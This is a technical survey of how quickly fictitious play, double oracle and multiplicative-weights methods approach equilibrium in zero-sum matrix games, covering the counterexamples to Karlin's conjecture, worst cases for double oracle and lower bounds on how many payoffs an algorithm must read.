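
### Karlin's conjecture and its counterexamples

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap in fictitious play falls like t^(−1/2) in every game, and the conjecture stood for 55 years. It was plausible because randomised learning methods reach that rate, and so did fictitious play in simulations.

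*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refutes the conjecture for players who may break ties however they like. In its game, the n-by-n identity matrix, the row player pays the column player 1 if both name the same number and nothing otherwise. The row player's best reply is therefore the number the column player has used least, and the column player's is the number the row player has used most. Ties are common, and with a suitable choice at each one, the gap shrinks only at the rate t^(−1/n).

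The construction nests a slow run of a smaller game inside a larger one. In the three-number game, suppose the column player has used all three numbers equally often and the row player has used 3 the most. The column player then repeats 3 while the row player plays 1 and 2, until the row player's three counts are equal. By then the column player has used 3 the most, so the row player avoids it. Both players then use only 1 and 2, breaking ties to follow the slowest run of the two-number game, until the column player's three counts are equal again.

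If the total gap is g when such a cycle starts, the cycle lasts about 9g rounds and adds an amount proportional to √g to the total gap. After i cycles, the total gap is on the order of i² and the number of rounds t is on the order of i³, so the duality gap is on the order of t^(−1/3). The same step extends this from three numbers to four, and so on.

Daskalakis and Pan refuted what they called Karlin's strong conjecture. They left open the weak conjecture, in which ties are broken randomly or by a fixed rule. Their simulations with random tie-breaking, on the identity matrix and on games with random entries, still suggested a convergence rate of t^(−1/2).

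*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproves the weak version of Karlin's conjecture. It constructs a ten-by-ten game in which the gap falls like t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first move, so no tie-breaking rule can improve the rate. The game is built from rock-paper-scissors, where fictitious play cycles through the three moves in ever longer runs. In rock-paper-scissors, with ties going to the lower-numbered move, the runs last 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, … rounds. After 9k² rounds the best move's total payoff is 2k, which gives the usual t^(−1/2) rate.

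Wang coupled three copies of rock-paper-scissors. While play stays in one copy, the totals in the next copy rise and those in the third fall, until the next copy's totals overtake the current copy's and play moves there. The gaps between the new copy's totals are then nearly what they would be early in a fresh game, when the leading total still rises quickly. The kth visit lasts about k² rounds and raises the leading total by about k. After k visits, about k³ rounds have passed and the leading total is about k². The players use the tenth strategy only in round 1, where it sets the starting totals.

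*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every integer k ≥ 2, a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap falls like t^(−1/k). Apart from a prescribed first move, every best reply is unique. Therefore no positive exponent, however small, works for all games.

The construction also starts from rock-paper-scissors. With suitable starting totals, play divides into phases, and phase q consists of runs of 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds. Each phase raises the leading total by 1, so the total rises by about 1/(9q) a round. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the phase number after t rounds is proportional to √t. The larger game has to keep the phase number low to make the total gap grow faster.

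The larger game repeatedly sends play back to an earlier phase of rock-paper-scissors. In stage q, the players go through phases q to 2q − 1, which take about q² rounds. An added endpoint action then becomes the best reply, because its payoffs keep its total below the leader's until the last of these phases ends and then put it just above. A series of reset actions follows. The early ones lower the totals of all the original actions, and the late ones raise them again until the differences between these totals are exactly those at the start of phase q + 1, though the totals themselves are higher. Since a best reply depends only on the differences, the players now replay the game from phase q + 1.

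Stage q lasts about q² rounds, so after t rounds the stage number is proportional to t^(1/3), and the leading total grows by an amount proportional to t^(−1/3) per round instead of t^(−1/2). Using the resulting game in place of rock-paper-scissors in the next construction gives t^(−1/4), and so on. Going from k to k + 1 takes one endpoint action and 2(k + 1) reset actions. The hard part is finding one fixed table of payoffs that makes every reset end at the right place, however long the stages become.

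The three researchers developed the games and the proof with ChatGPT and Gemini. Their work began in the summer of 2026 and first produced a game with rate t^(−1/4). Further exchanges with ChatGPT led to the whole family, and an early internal version of Gemini 4 Pro helped simplify the proof. The researchers checked the argument themselves, and a version in the proof checker Lean covers the full construction. A team at Google obtained a similar result with an internal Gemini model at about the same time.

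### What the exponent costs

If the gap were exactly t^(−1/k), reaching a gap of ε would take ε^(−k) rounds.

| k | Strategies per player | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Rounds for a gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 3 | 11 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 4 | 20 | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

These figures assume a constant of 1, but the constants of the actual games are far smaller. In the 11-strategy game that Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono print, the payoffs of the opening move are about 400,000 times as large as any others. When the payoffs are rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, the long-run gap is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ times t^(−1/3). For the 20-strategy game, the constant is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁶.

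The printed game is therefore not slow at ordinary accuracy. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its total gap is about 1 after the opening move and stays near there for a very long time, so the duality gap is close to 1/t and drops below 0.01 after about 100 rounds. The slower rate takes over only after roughly 10¹⁶ rounds. The numbers were chosen to make the proof work, and the paper does not claim that such extreme payoffs are necessary. The theorem refutes Karlin's conjecture, which is about what happens as t goes to infinity, but the value of these particular games can still be found quickly to two decimal places. The theorem does not settle whether a game with moderate payoffs can be slow at that accuracy without help from ties.

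### Where the square-root rate holds

Karlin's rate has been proved for two families of games. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves it for one of them, tables with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, provided that each player breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. The bound is a constant times the largest entry divided by √t, regardless of the number of strategies. The identity matrix belongs to this family, so the slow runs of Daskalakis and Pan depend entirely on their tie-breaking. The dependence on t cannot be improved, because the n × n identity matrix has a lower bound on the order of 1/(n√t).

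The diagonal two-by-two game above illustrates the proof. Its total gap is 1 after the first round and rises by 1/2 in rounds 4, 17, 20, 28, 59 and 70. After 100 rounds it is 4, so the duality gap is 0.04. The total gap can rise only when a player's best reply changes, and each rise is bounded. A full cycle of changes can't finish until the strategies that are behind catch up, and they are behind by about as much as the total gap. If each cycle adds a constant to the total gap, cycle s takes on the order of s rounds, so K cycles take on the order of K² rounds and leave a total gap on the order of K. The total gap therefore grows like √t in the long run.

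The waiting times also show why a short run is weak evidence about the rate. The UCLA notes conclude that the gap falls like 1/t because the total gap in their three-by-three example stays between 4 and 6 from round 9 on. In the two-by-two game, the total gap is constant from round 4 to round 16 and from round 28 to round 58, but it keeps growing over longer runs.

The other family generalises rock-paper-scissors. Three or more strategies are arranged in a ring, and each beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest. The stakes may differ from pair to pair. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the t^(−1/2) rate for all these games under any tie-breaking rule, even an adversarial one, provided both players start from the same strategy and make the same choices afterwards. Play then goes around the ring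 in a fixed order, and the length of each phase is at least proportional to the total gap at its start. If all the stakes are equal, a particular fixed tie-breaking rule keeps the total gap bounded, so the duality gap falls like 1/t.

Both proofs rely on the order in which best replies follow one another, and the counterexamples are built by changing that order. Play converges at Karlin's rate in rock-paper-scissors, but adding a few well-chosen strategies makes it slower. Nobody has a general description of the games in which the rate holds, and the conjecture is still open for games with random entries.

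### Searching for the step size

Christopher Harris showed in 1998 that the gap falls like 1/t in continuous-time fictitious play, where players adjust their mixtures without pause. The total gap, meaning the gap times t, stays constant because each player switches as soon as another reply becomes better. In discrete rounds, a player overshoots by part of a round, and the total gap grows by the overshoot. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, try to get the faster rate in discrete rounds by choosing how far to move.

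Each round of fictitious play replaces each player's mix with a weighted average of the old mix and the new best reply. The weight η on the new reply is 1/(t+1) in every game. A greedy version chooses the η between 0 and 1 that minimizes the duality gap, but it can get stuck. Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply, and the greedy weight is 2/3, which leaves both players with 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper. Paper and scissors are now equally good replies. If both players break the tie in favor of paper, any move towards it widens the gap, so the greedy weight is 0 and the mixes stop changing.

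Almost Greedy Fictitious Play avoids this by searching only for step sizes between a small positive number δ and 1. When no step would help, the method still takes a step of size δ, which breaks the tie, and the next step can then make progress. If the best replies stay the same during a step of size η, the duality gap is multiplied by exactly 1 − η.

How large a step a player can take before the best reply changes depends on the margin, which is the difference in payoff between the best reply and the best strategy that is not a best reply. Markakis and Santorinaios introduce a number κ for the ratio of the smaller of the two players' margins to the duality gap. If that margin is at least κ times the gap, a step of at least κ/2 times the gap is available, and the gap falls by at least κ/4 times its square over two rounds. Solving this recurrence gives a gap of at most about 8/(κT) after T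 rounds. This 1/T rate holds down to a floor on the order of √(δ/κ), where the steps of size δ increase the gap as much as the other steps reduce it.

The rate is "instance-dependent" because κ depends on the game, and κ may account for all of the game's difficulty. With κ = 0.01, the formula gives 80,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01. With κ = 10⁻⁶, it gives 800 million. If the gap were exactly 1/√t, it would take 10,000 rounds. The paper does not bound κ from below for any general class of games.

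The paper defines κ as the largest value of the ratio over all pairs of strategies, but the proof uses it as a lower bound on the ratio at every step. Defining κ as the smallest value over all pairs would not help, because that is usually zero. In the two-by-two game, let p put slightly more than 1/3 on row 1 and let the column player always choose column 1. The duality gap is then about 1/3, while the column player's margin can be arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem therefore makes sense only if κ is the smallest ratio that occurs during the run, which nobody knows in advance.

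The experiments are still encouraging. On games with entries drawn from a normal distribution and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap fell roughly like n/T for both n = 50 and n = 500. On a 50-by-50 game, ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds to reach a gap of 10⁻⁴, while the new method took a little over 4 seconds. In rock-paper-scissors with δ = 10⁻⁴, the gap reached its floor just under 10⁻² and stopped falling.

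Running time matters more than the number of rounds in this comparison, since each round takes longer. The search for η takes about 50 trials to reach machine precision, and every trial needs the duality gap at a new pair of mixes. A program that keeps all the row and column totals can compute the gap from them. With only best-response oracles, each trial would need two calls and the payoffs of both replies, so a round would take about 100 calls instead of 2.

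### How the rate depends on the number of strategies

For ordinary fictitious play with n strategies per player, Robinson's argument guarantees an exponent of at least 1/(2n − 2). With adversarial tie-breaking the exponent can be as low as 1/n, so the upper and lower bounds on the exponent are within a factor of two. The bounds are much further apart without ties, where the games of Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono have an exponent of 1/(√(n+5) − 1), which shrinks only like 1/√n.

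At n = 76, for example, the gap in their game shrinks as t^(−1/8), compared with t^(−1/76) for the identity matrix with ties broken adversarially and t^(−1/150) for Robinson's bound. With a constant of 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 at these rates would take 10¹⁶, 10¹⁵² and 10³⁰⁰ rounds, respectively. They ask whether some family of n-by-n games without ties has an exponent proportional to 1/n. They do not think their construction uses the fewest possible strategies, and they already have a seven-by-seven game with the t^(−1/3) rate, for which Wang used ten strategies.

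## Does it help to solve the small game made of the best responses found so far?

In the two-by-two game, fictitious play found both rows by round 2 and both columns by round 5, then spent the remaining rounds adjusting their proportions. Linear programming can compute those proportions directly, because the best responses found so far usually form a small table. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) presents the double oracle algorithm, which is built on this idea.

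### The algorithm and its cost

1. Start with one row and one column.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which each player may use only the strategies found so far. Its solution is a pair of mixed strategies, p and q.
3. Ask the oracles for a best column against p and a best row against q, out of all N. The payoffs of these two replies are a ceiling and a floor for the value of the full game.
4. Stop if the ceiling and the floor are within ε of each other. Otherwise add both replies and return to step 2.

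In the two-by-two game, the method starts with row 1 and column 1, and the first round adds row 2. The row player then plays row 2, so the second round adds column 2, the best reply. The third round solves the whole game and gives its value, 1/3.

The algorithm always terminates. Suppose neither reply in some round is new, and let w be the value of the restricted game. No column found so far earns more than w against p, and the best column against p is one of them, so the ceiling is at most w. By the same reasoning, the floor is at least w. The floor can't exceed the ceiling, so both equal w, which is therefore the value of the full game. So every round that does not end the run adds at least one strategy. Only 2N − 2 strategies can be added, so the run takes at most 2N − 1 rounds.

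*CAP-DO* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for any starting sets and lets a learned model propose those sets. Good proposals can shorten the run, and the answer is still correct when a proposal is bad because the oracles search all the strategies.

In round t the restricted table has at most t rows and t columns, so the algorithm has read at most t² entries. Evaluating the two replies takes up to 2t more, but the next round's table uses the same entries, so the bracket needs no extra queries. A run of 100 rounds takes about 10,000 payoff queries and 200 oracle calls, whatever N is. Without oracles, the algorithm needs up to 2N queries a round, as fictitious play does. If it adds nearly every strategy, it reads nearly the whole table and solves a long series of linear programs, which is slower than solving the game directly.

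### Climbing one number at a time

*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives a simple worst case, the bigger-number game. Both players name a number from 1 to N. The higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. With payoffs rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the column player receives 1 for a win by exactly one, 3/4 for any other win, 1/2 for a draw, 1/4 for a loss by more than one, and 0 for a loss by exactly one. In the only equilibrium, both players name N.

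Suppose both players start with 1. The best reply to 1 is 2, which wins double. In the restricted game on {1, 2}, both players name 2, and the best reply to 2 is 3. Each round adds one number, so the algorithm needs N rounds to reach an equilibrium that consists of a single pure strategy.

The upper bound stays at 1 and the lower bound at 0 for the first N − 1 rounds, and both jump to 1/2 in round N, so the bracket shows no progress before then. Its midpoint is correct throughout, but only because the game is symmetric. If the payoff when both players name N is changed to any number c between 1/4 and 3/4, naming N is still optimal for both players and the value is c. The first N − 1 rounds never read c, so they run exactly as before and the midpoint is still 1/2.

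Starting from random numbers helps little. Against any mix of numbers up to M, the best reply is at most M + 1, so the highest number found rises by at most one a round. With probability about 1/4 both players start in the lower half, and the run then takes at least about N/2 rounds. But Dziwoki and Horčík prove that a version with random noise in the oracles needs only on the order of log N rounds on this game.

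### When only the exact answer is slow

The identity matrix, on which fictitious play can be very slow, is a guessing game for the column player. Its only equilibrium is uniform play over all N numbers, so double oracle must find every number to reach it, though an approximate answer can come much sooner.

If ties go to strategies already found, the row player adds a new number that the column player does not yet guess, and the column player adds it in the next round. After 2t − 1 rounds, both players have the same t numbers and mix them equally. The upper bound on the value is then 1/t and the lower bound is 0. Reaching a gap of 0.01 therefore takes 199 rounds, whether N is a thousand or a trillion.

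Zhang and Sandholm give this 1/t rate as a general property of the game, but it depends on how the oracle breaks ties. While the row player is one number ahead, every number that the column player has not found is an equally good reply for the row player. If the oracle returns a new one each time, the row player stays one ahead and can put all the weight on the newest number. The column player's best reply is to guess that number, so the ceiling stays at 1 for N rounds.

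### Short rules, exponentially many rounds

N rounds is few compared with the table's N² entries, but many large games have short rules, and N can be exponential in the length of those rules. Zhang and Sandholm turn the bigger-number game into a game with short rules. Each player writes a number in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing the other's digits. The game only has to track the difference between the two numbers so far. If one player leads by exactly one, the lead stays at one only if the leader writes 0 next and the other player writes 1. Otherwise the lead grows to two or more, and it can never fall back to one.

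Three continuing states per digit (level, one ahead and one behind) are therefore enough. About 60 states describe a game with k = 20 digits and more than a million pure strategies per player, and about 150 describe one with 50 digits and 10¹⁵ pure strategies per player. Double oracle needs on the order of 2ᵏ rounds on average from random starting strategies.

Their other examples are somewhat less general but use simpler games. The table lists the four zero-sum results. Each game has on the order of k states and requires about 2ᵏ rounds.

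| Game | Do players see the state? | Start | Choices among ties | Slow for errors below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | Yes | Any | Any | About 2⁻ᵏ |
| Bigger number, double pay for winning by one | No | Random | No ties occur | A constant |
| Bigger number, equal pay for every win | Yes | Random | Adversarial best replies | A constant |
| One of k single-move games, drawn at random | Yes | Adversarial | Adversarial best replies and restricted solutions | About 1/k |

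With equal payoffs, every higher number is a best response, so the climb goes one step at a time only if an adversary picks the lowest of them. In the last game, which is a tree (only one sequence of moves leads to each state), the adversary keeps supplying responses that gain the column player nothing. Zhang and Sandholm note that adding a response only when it gains at least some fixed α > 0 avoids the problem in this example but does not speed up the others.

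The distinction matters for games such as poker, which can be written as trees. Zhang and Sandholm left open whether any tree-shaped game forces exponentially many rounds without adversarial choices. (They have a fifth example, also a tree, but it is not zero-sum.)

### Why practice looks different

In practice, double oracle runs are usually short. McMahan and colleagues planned routes for a robot crossing a mapped building, where an opponent secretly places sensors and the robot is penalized for distance travelled and for being seen. They used Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm as the row player's oracle. Their seven test problems took between 14 and 47 rounds. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor settings, double oracle took 30 rounds and 18 seconds, against 8,713 seconds for a direct linear program, though part of that difference arose because the solver ran short of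 memory. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are enough for strong play even in games too large to enumerate. They cite versions of StarCraft and of the board game Stratego, where learned policies replace exact best replies. Strong play is a looser target than a narrow bracket on the game's value, so some of the contrast with the theory comes from stopping earlier.

When double oracle finishes in few rounds, the usual explanation is that the equilibrium mixes few strategies. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) tested this on games with random payoffs. It held the number of columns fixed, which limits how many rows the equilibrium can use, and added rows. The number of rows its method found levelled off at a value that depended on how many strategies the equilibrium mixed. In square symmetric games with random entries, however, the equilibrium uses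 about half of the N strategies on average, so double oracle needs at least around N/2 rounds to reach the exact solution.

A small equilibrium does not guarantee a short run either. The equilibrium of the bigger-number game uses one strategy per player, but the game is slow because each reply is the best one only against the number just below it, and the next reply beats it. In route planning, a path that avoids several likely sensor positions stays useful when the opponent shifts the mix slightly, and the oracle never proposes a path with loops. This plausibly explains the short runs, but no theorem identifies the games that have this property.

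### Variants with guarantees

Dinh and colleagues replace the linear program with weighted random play, the subject of the next section, on the strategies found so far. Whenever an oracle returns a new strategy, that player's weights reset to equal. If the players have found k₁ and k₂ strategies after T rounds, the gap is at most

√(k₁·ln k₁/(2T)) + √(k₂·ln k₂/(2T)).

They describe k as depending on the size of the equilibrium mix and not on N. The bigger-number game is a counterexample, because here too the highest number found rises by at most one a round, and the gap is at least 1/2 until a player finds N. Even a small k does not guarantee fewer rounds. Weighted play on the full table has the same bound with ln N in place of k·ln k, so for a million strategies the new bound is better only when k is 7 or less. The method does save work per round, because it updates k weights instead of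 N.

The factor k comes from resetting the weights. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) removes the reset. A new strategy's average payoff against all the opponent's past mixes equals its payoff against their average, so one evaluation gives the weight the strategy would have had if it had been present from the start. If two old strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one has weight 3, the player plays them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each 1/3.

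The resulting bound is on the order of √(k/T), provided that newly added strategies do not receive nearly all the play too often. Measurements support that condition, but the paper does not prove it in general. The bound also covers only deviations to strategies already found, so a missing strategy can leave a large gap in the full game. In experiments on small poker games and random matrices, the best strength for the reconstructed history varied from game to game, and Wang and colleagues chose it in hindsight.

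Changing how a player mixes the strategies found so far cannot remove the worst case. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed rule that computes the mix only from the payoffs among those strategies, there is an N-by-N game on which the rule either never finds an equilibrium or finds one only after adding all N strategies. The proof builds the game one strategy at a time. Each new strategy beats all the earlier ones and is the best reply to the current mix, but not to any earlier mix. The last strategy beats all the others, so it is an equilibrium by itself.

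Their alternative uses information from outside the table. It samples several random mixes of the strategies found so far, asks the oracle for a reply to each, and keeps the reply that leaves the enlarged set least exploitable in the full game. On games built to defeat a given rule, whose equilibrium mixes S strategies, the expected number of additions approaches 2 + 2S as the number of sampled mixes grows, or four when the equilibrium is pure. The number of samples needed depends on a constant of the game that could be very small, and the count excludes the oracle calls used to compare candidates. Zhang and colleagues have no comparable bound for general games.

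In games with several moves, another change is to add single actions at each decision point instead of whole strategies. The number of expansions is then at most the number of information sets, the situations that a player can tell apart. The total work can still be large, because extensive-form double oracle halves its error tolerance for the restricted game at every expansion, and the number of rounds needed to solve that game grows like one over the tolerance squared. Twenty expansions therefore multiply the rounds by 4²⁰, about a trillion.

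Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, prove that the number of samples this takes can be exponential in the number of information sets. Their Periodic Double Oracle calls the oracles at regular intervals instead, which makes the number of samples polynomial. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) attributes part of the remaining sampling to restarting from scratch after each expansion, a problem that Wang and colleagues also address in matrix games.

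## How does weighted random play find the value, and how many payoffs does it read?

Fictitious play and double oracle can take N rounds or more even at low accuracy, because each round adds at most one new strategy per player. The multiplicative weights method, also called Hedge, gives every strategy some probability from the start and gradually moves probability towards the strategies that have done well. It needs on the order of log N/ε² rounds in every game, but it has to update every strategy in every round.

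### The update rule

Littlestone and Warmuth developed the weighting scheme for combining predictions, and Freund and Schapire applied it to zero-sum games in 1999. Each player keeps the same running totals as in fictitious play.

1. Every row and every column starts with a total of 0.
2. In each round, the row player plays row i with probability proportional to exp(−η·Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is what row i would have lost so far against the column player's past play. The column player plays column j with probability proportional to exp(η·Kⱼ), where Kⱼ is what column j would have earned.
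3. Both players add the round's payoffs to their totals.

The positive number η is the learning rate. If η is tiny, both players stay close to uniform play for a long time, and if it is huge, each player puts nearly all the probability on the strategy with the best total, as in fictitious play.

In the two-by-two game (payoff 1 at row 1 and column 1, 1/2 at row 2 and column 2, and 0 elsewhere), suppose η = 1 and the column player opens with column 1. Playing row 1 would have lost 1 and playing row 2 would have lost nothing, so their weights become e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and 1. The row player's probability of choosing row 1 drops from 0.50 to 0.27, whereas fictitious play would have dropped it to 0.

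### Why the regret is small

After T rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret of a Hedge player, measured against the best single strategy in hindsight, is at most

ln N/η + ηT/8,

whatever the opponent does. The proof follows the sum W of the row player's weights, which starts at N.

- At the end, W is at least the weight of the best row, which is exp(−ηL*), where L* is the smallest total.
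- In each round, W is multiplied by the average of exp(−η·loss) over the rows, weighted by the row player's current probabilities. By the bound behind Hoeffding's inequality, this factor is at most exp(−η·u + η²/8), where u is the row player's expected loss in that round.

Multiplying the T factors gives exp(−ηL*) ≤ N·exp(−η·U + η²T/8), where U is the row player's total expected loss. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives U − L* ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8.

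As η grows, the first term falls because the player finds the good rows sooner, but the second rises because the player also overreacts to single rounds. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N/T), where the regret bound is √(T·ln N/2). With a million rows and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 263, or about 0.026 per round.

### From low regret to the value

Freund and Schapire's step from regret to equilibrium takes two lines. Let both players use Hedge, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of their mixed strategies over T rounds. The row player's regret is the total expected payoff minus T·minᵢ(Gq̄)ᵢ, and the column player's regret is T·maxⱼ(p̄ᵀG)ⱼ minus the same total payoff. Adding the two cancels the total payoff and leaves

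sum of the regrets = T·(maxⱼ(p̄ᵀG)ⱼ − minᵢ(Gq̄)ᵢ),

which is T times the duality gap of the average strategies. The relation is exact and holds for any way of playing, as Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, points out. The averages are therefore close to an equilibrium exactly when the two regrets add up to little.

With Hedge on both sides, the gap is at most √(2 ln N/T), so 2 ln N/ε² rounds bring it down to ε. For N = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 that is 2,764 rounds. (Optimistic versions of Hedge, which guess the next round's payoffs in advance, need only on the order of 1/ε rounds. They belong to the section on accuracy.)

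The average payoff per round also estimates the value v. The lower bound on v is the average payoff minus the row player's regret per round, and the upper bound is the average payoff plus the column player's regret per round. So the average payoff differs from v by at most the larger of the two regrets, which is 0.05 in the example.

The argument also proves the minimax theorem, which it never assumes. The duality gap is at least as large as the difference between the two sides of the minimax equation, and Hedge can make the gap arbitrarily small, so the difference is zero.

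### Sampling the moves

Hedge as described so far reads too many payoffs. Its mixed strategies put some probability on all N strategies, so computing the exact expected payoff of one row takes N look-ups, and doing so for every row requires reading the whole table.

In *A Sublinear-time Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Matrix Games*, Grigoriadis and Khachiyan (1994) let each player draw a single move per round from the current probabilities. If the column player draws column j, every row's total grows by that row's entry in column j, and if the row player draws row i, every column's total grows by its entry in row i. Each round reads one row and one column of the N × N table, or 2N − 1 entries. Elbassioni, Makino and colleagues, in *On Randomized Fictitious Play for Approximating Saddle Points Over Convex Sets*, describe the method as fictitious play with the choice of the best total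 smoothed out. The method needs on the order of log N/ε² rounds to reach a gap of ε, and each round takes time proportional to N. At a fixed accuracy, the running time is proportional to N log N, far below the N² steps needed to read the whole table.

Dziwoki and Horčík give explicit constants. They prove that

T = ((2 + √(2 ln N))/ε)²

rounds bring the gap down to ε with probability at least 1/2. (They study fictitious play with random noise, which draws each move with exactly the Hedge probabilities.) Sampling adds luck to each player's regret. By the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, with probability at least 3/4 the luck costs a player no more than √T, so that player's regret is at most √T·(1 + √(ln N/2)). Both players' bounds hold together with probability at least 1/2. Adding them and dividing by T gives the formula.

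For a million strategies and ε = 0.1, T is 5,266. The table gives the cost at the same accuracy for other sizes.

| N | Rounds | Payoffs read | Entries in the table | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,269 | 6.5 million | 1 million | more than all |
| 10,000 | 3,959 | 79 million | 100 million | 79% |
| 100,000 | 4,622 | 0.92 billion | 10 billion | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5,266 | 10.5 billion | 1 trillion | 1% |
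| 1 billion | 7,120 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ | 0.001% |

At N = 1,000, reading the whole table and solving the linear program takes fewer payoff reads than weighted random play. The same is true for a million strategies if ε is 0.01, since the number of rounds increases a hundredfold and the method would read slightly more than a trillion entries.

### Checking and restarting

A run fails with probability at most 1/2, but a program can always detect failure without reading more payoffs. As in fictitious play, it divides the largest column total and the smallest row total by T to get the exact ends of the bracket that the frequencies of the drawn moves give for the game's value.

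If the bracket is still wider than ε after T rounds, the program starts again with new random draws. It needs at most two runs on average. The random draws affect the running time, but the final answer is always correct. A program can also check the bracket after every round and stop as soon as it is narrow enough, as Dziwoki and Horčík's version does.

The drawn rows form a small mix of the kind that Lipton and Young proved exists. Repeated play uses up to 5,266 rows, counting repeats, while their argument requires 691. However, repeated play finds its rows without knowing an optimal strategy.

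### A tighter count

Some of the 5,266 rounds are needed only because the proof allows for each player's bad luck separately. Elbassioni and colleagues describe an analysis, going back to Grigoriadis and Khachiyan, that follows both players at once by using the product of their weight sums.

Suppose the expected payoff in a round is u. The row player's weight sum is then multiplied by at most exp(−ηu + η²/8) on average, and the column player's by at most exp(ηu + η²/8). Given the past, the two draws are independent, so the expected product grows by a factor of at most exp(η²/4), and u drops out. After T rounds the expected product is at most N²·exp(η²T/4), while the actual product is at least exp(ηT·gap). By Markov's inequality, with η = 2ε, the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

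ln(N²/δ)/ε²

rounds. For a million strategies and ε = 0.1, this gives 2,833 rounds for a failure probability of 1/2 and 3,224 for a failure probability of 1/100. Sampling thus adds only a few rounds to the 2,764 that exact expected payoffs would need, and 2,833 rounds read about 5.7 billion entries.

Goldberg and Roth's method makes the same order of payoff queries as weighted random play. *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* quotes their success probability as 1 − N^(−1/8), which is about 82% for a million strategies. The paper uses their method as a subroutine and also needs the payoff of every pure strategy against the resulting strategies. To estimate these payoffs, it draws a second sample of 8 ln N/ε² payoffs for each row and each column. When the output is the frequencies of the drawn moves, the running totals already contain the pure strategies'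 payoffs.

### What a deterministic method must read

A deterministic algorithm cannot take this shortcut. In the section on sampled payoffs, an adversary answers 1 to the first N/10 look-ups in each column and 0 to later ones, so the algorithm must read a tenth of the table before it can tell whether the value is 1 or at most 0.1. If the adversary instead answers 1 to the first αN look-ups in each column, for any α between 0 and 1, the algorithm must read a share α of the table to tell whether the value is 1 or at most α.

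No estimate can be within ε of both 1 and α when they are more than 2ε apart. The algorithm must therefore read at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the table, which is 80% for ε = 0.1. At ε = 1/2 the bound is zero, which is consistent with the fact that 1/2 is then always within ε of the value.

Finding good strategies without stating the value is not much easier. In *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, the adversary decides which column is full of 1s after the algorithm has named its strategies. If the algorithm has made fewer than αN²/2 look-ups, at least half of the columns are still candidates, and the column player's mix gives one of them a probability below 2/N. The adversary fills that column with 1s. The column player could have earned 1 by choosing it but uses it almost never, so the strategies are not a (1/2 − α)-equilibrium. A 1/2-equilibrium takes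 only 2N − 1 look-ups.

### What a randomised method must read

Randomised algorithms that use only payoff queries still need a number of look-ups proportional to N. A table with a 1 in every cell has value 1. If we replace every entry in a randomly chosen row with 0, the row player can choose that row every time and lose nothing, so the value drops to 0.

The algorithm reads the same payoffs from both tables until it looks into the changed row, and k look-ups find that row with probability at most k/N. Suppose the algorithm's error is below 1/2 with probability at least 2/3 on every table. Then on the table of 1s, its answer is above 1/2 with probability at least 2/3. On the changed table it gives the same answer, which is now wrong, unless it has found the changed row. To be right with probability at least 2/3 there too, it has to find the row with probability at least 1/3, which takes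 at least N/3 look-ups, or 333,334 for a million strategies. The argument doesn't apply to methods with a best-response oracle, which would name the row in one call.

Hazan and Koren call the linear bound folklore. In *Sublinear Optimization for Machine Learning*, Clarkson, Hazan and Woodruff (2010) prove lower bounds for several machine learning problems in the same way, by hiding a single decisive number. One of these problems is linear classification, a game in which one player picks a point in a ball instead of a probability distribution. They prove that for this game the number of payoffs read must also grow like 1/ε².

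*Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries* constructs matrix games that give a lower bound on look-ups that grows as ε shrinks. Every column has a single 0 in a random row and 1s elsewhere, except that one column may be all 1s. If there is an all-1s column, the value is 1. Otherwise the value is at most 1 − 1/N, because the row player can hold every column to that by playing uniformly. An algorithm can rule out a column only by finding its 0, which takes about N/2 look-ups on average, so it needs on the order of N² look-ups to tell the two cases apart. The paper's bound for a 1/(6N)-equilibrium, given in the first section, uses this idea.

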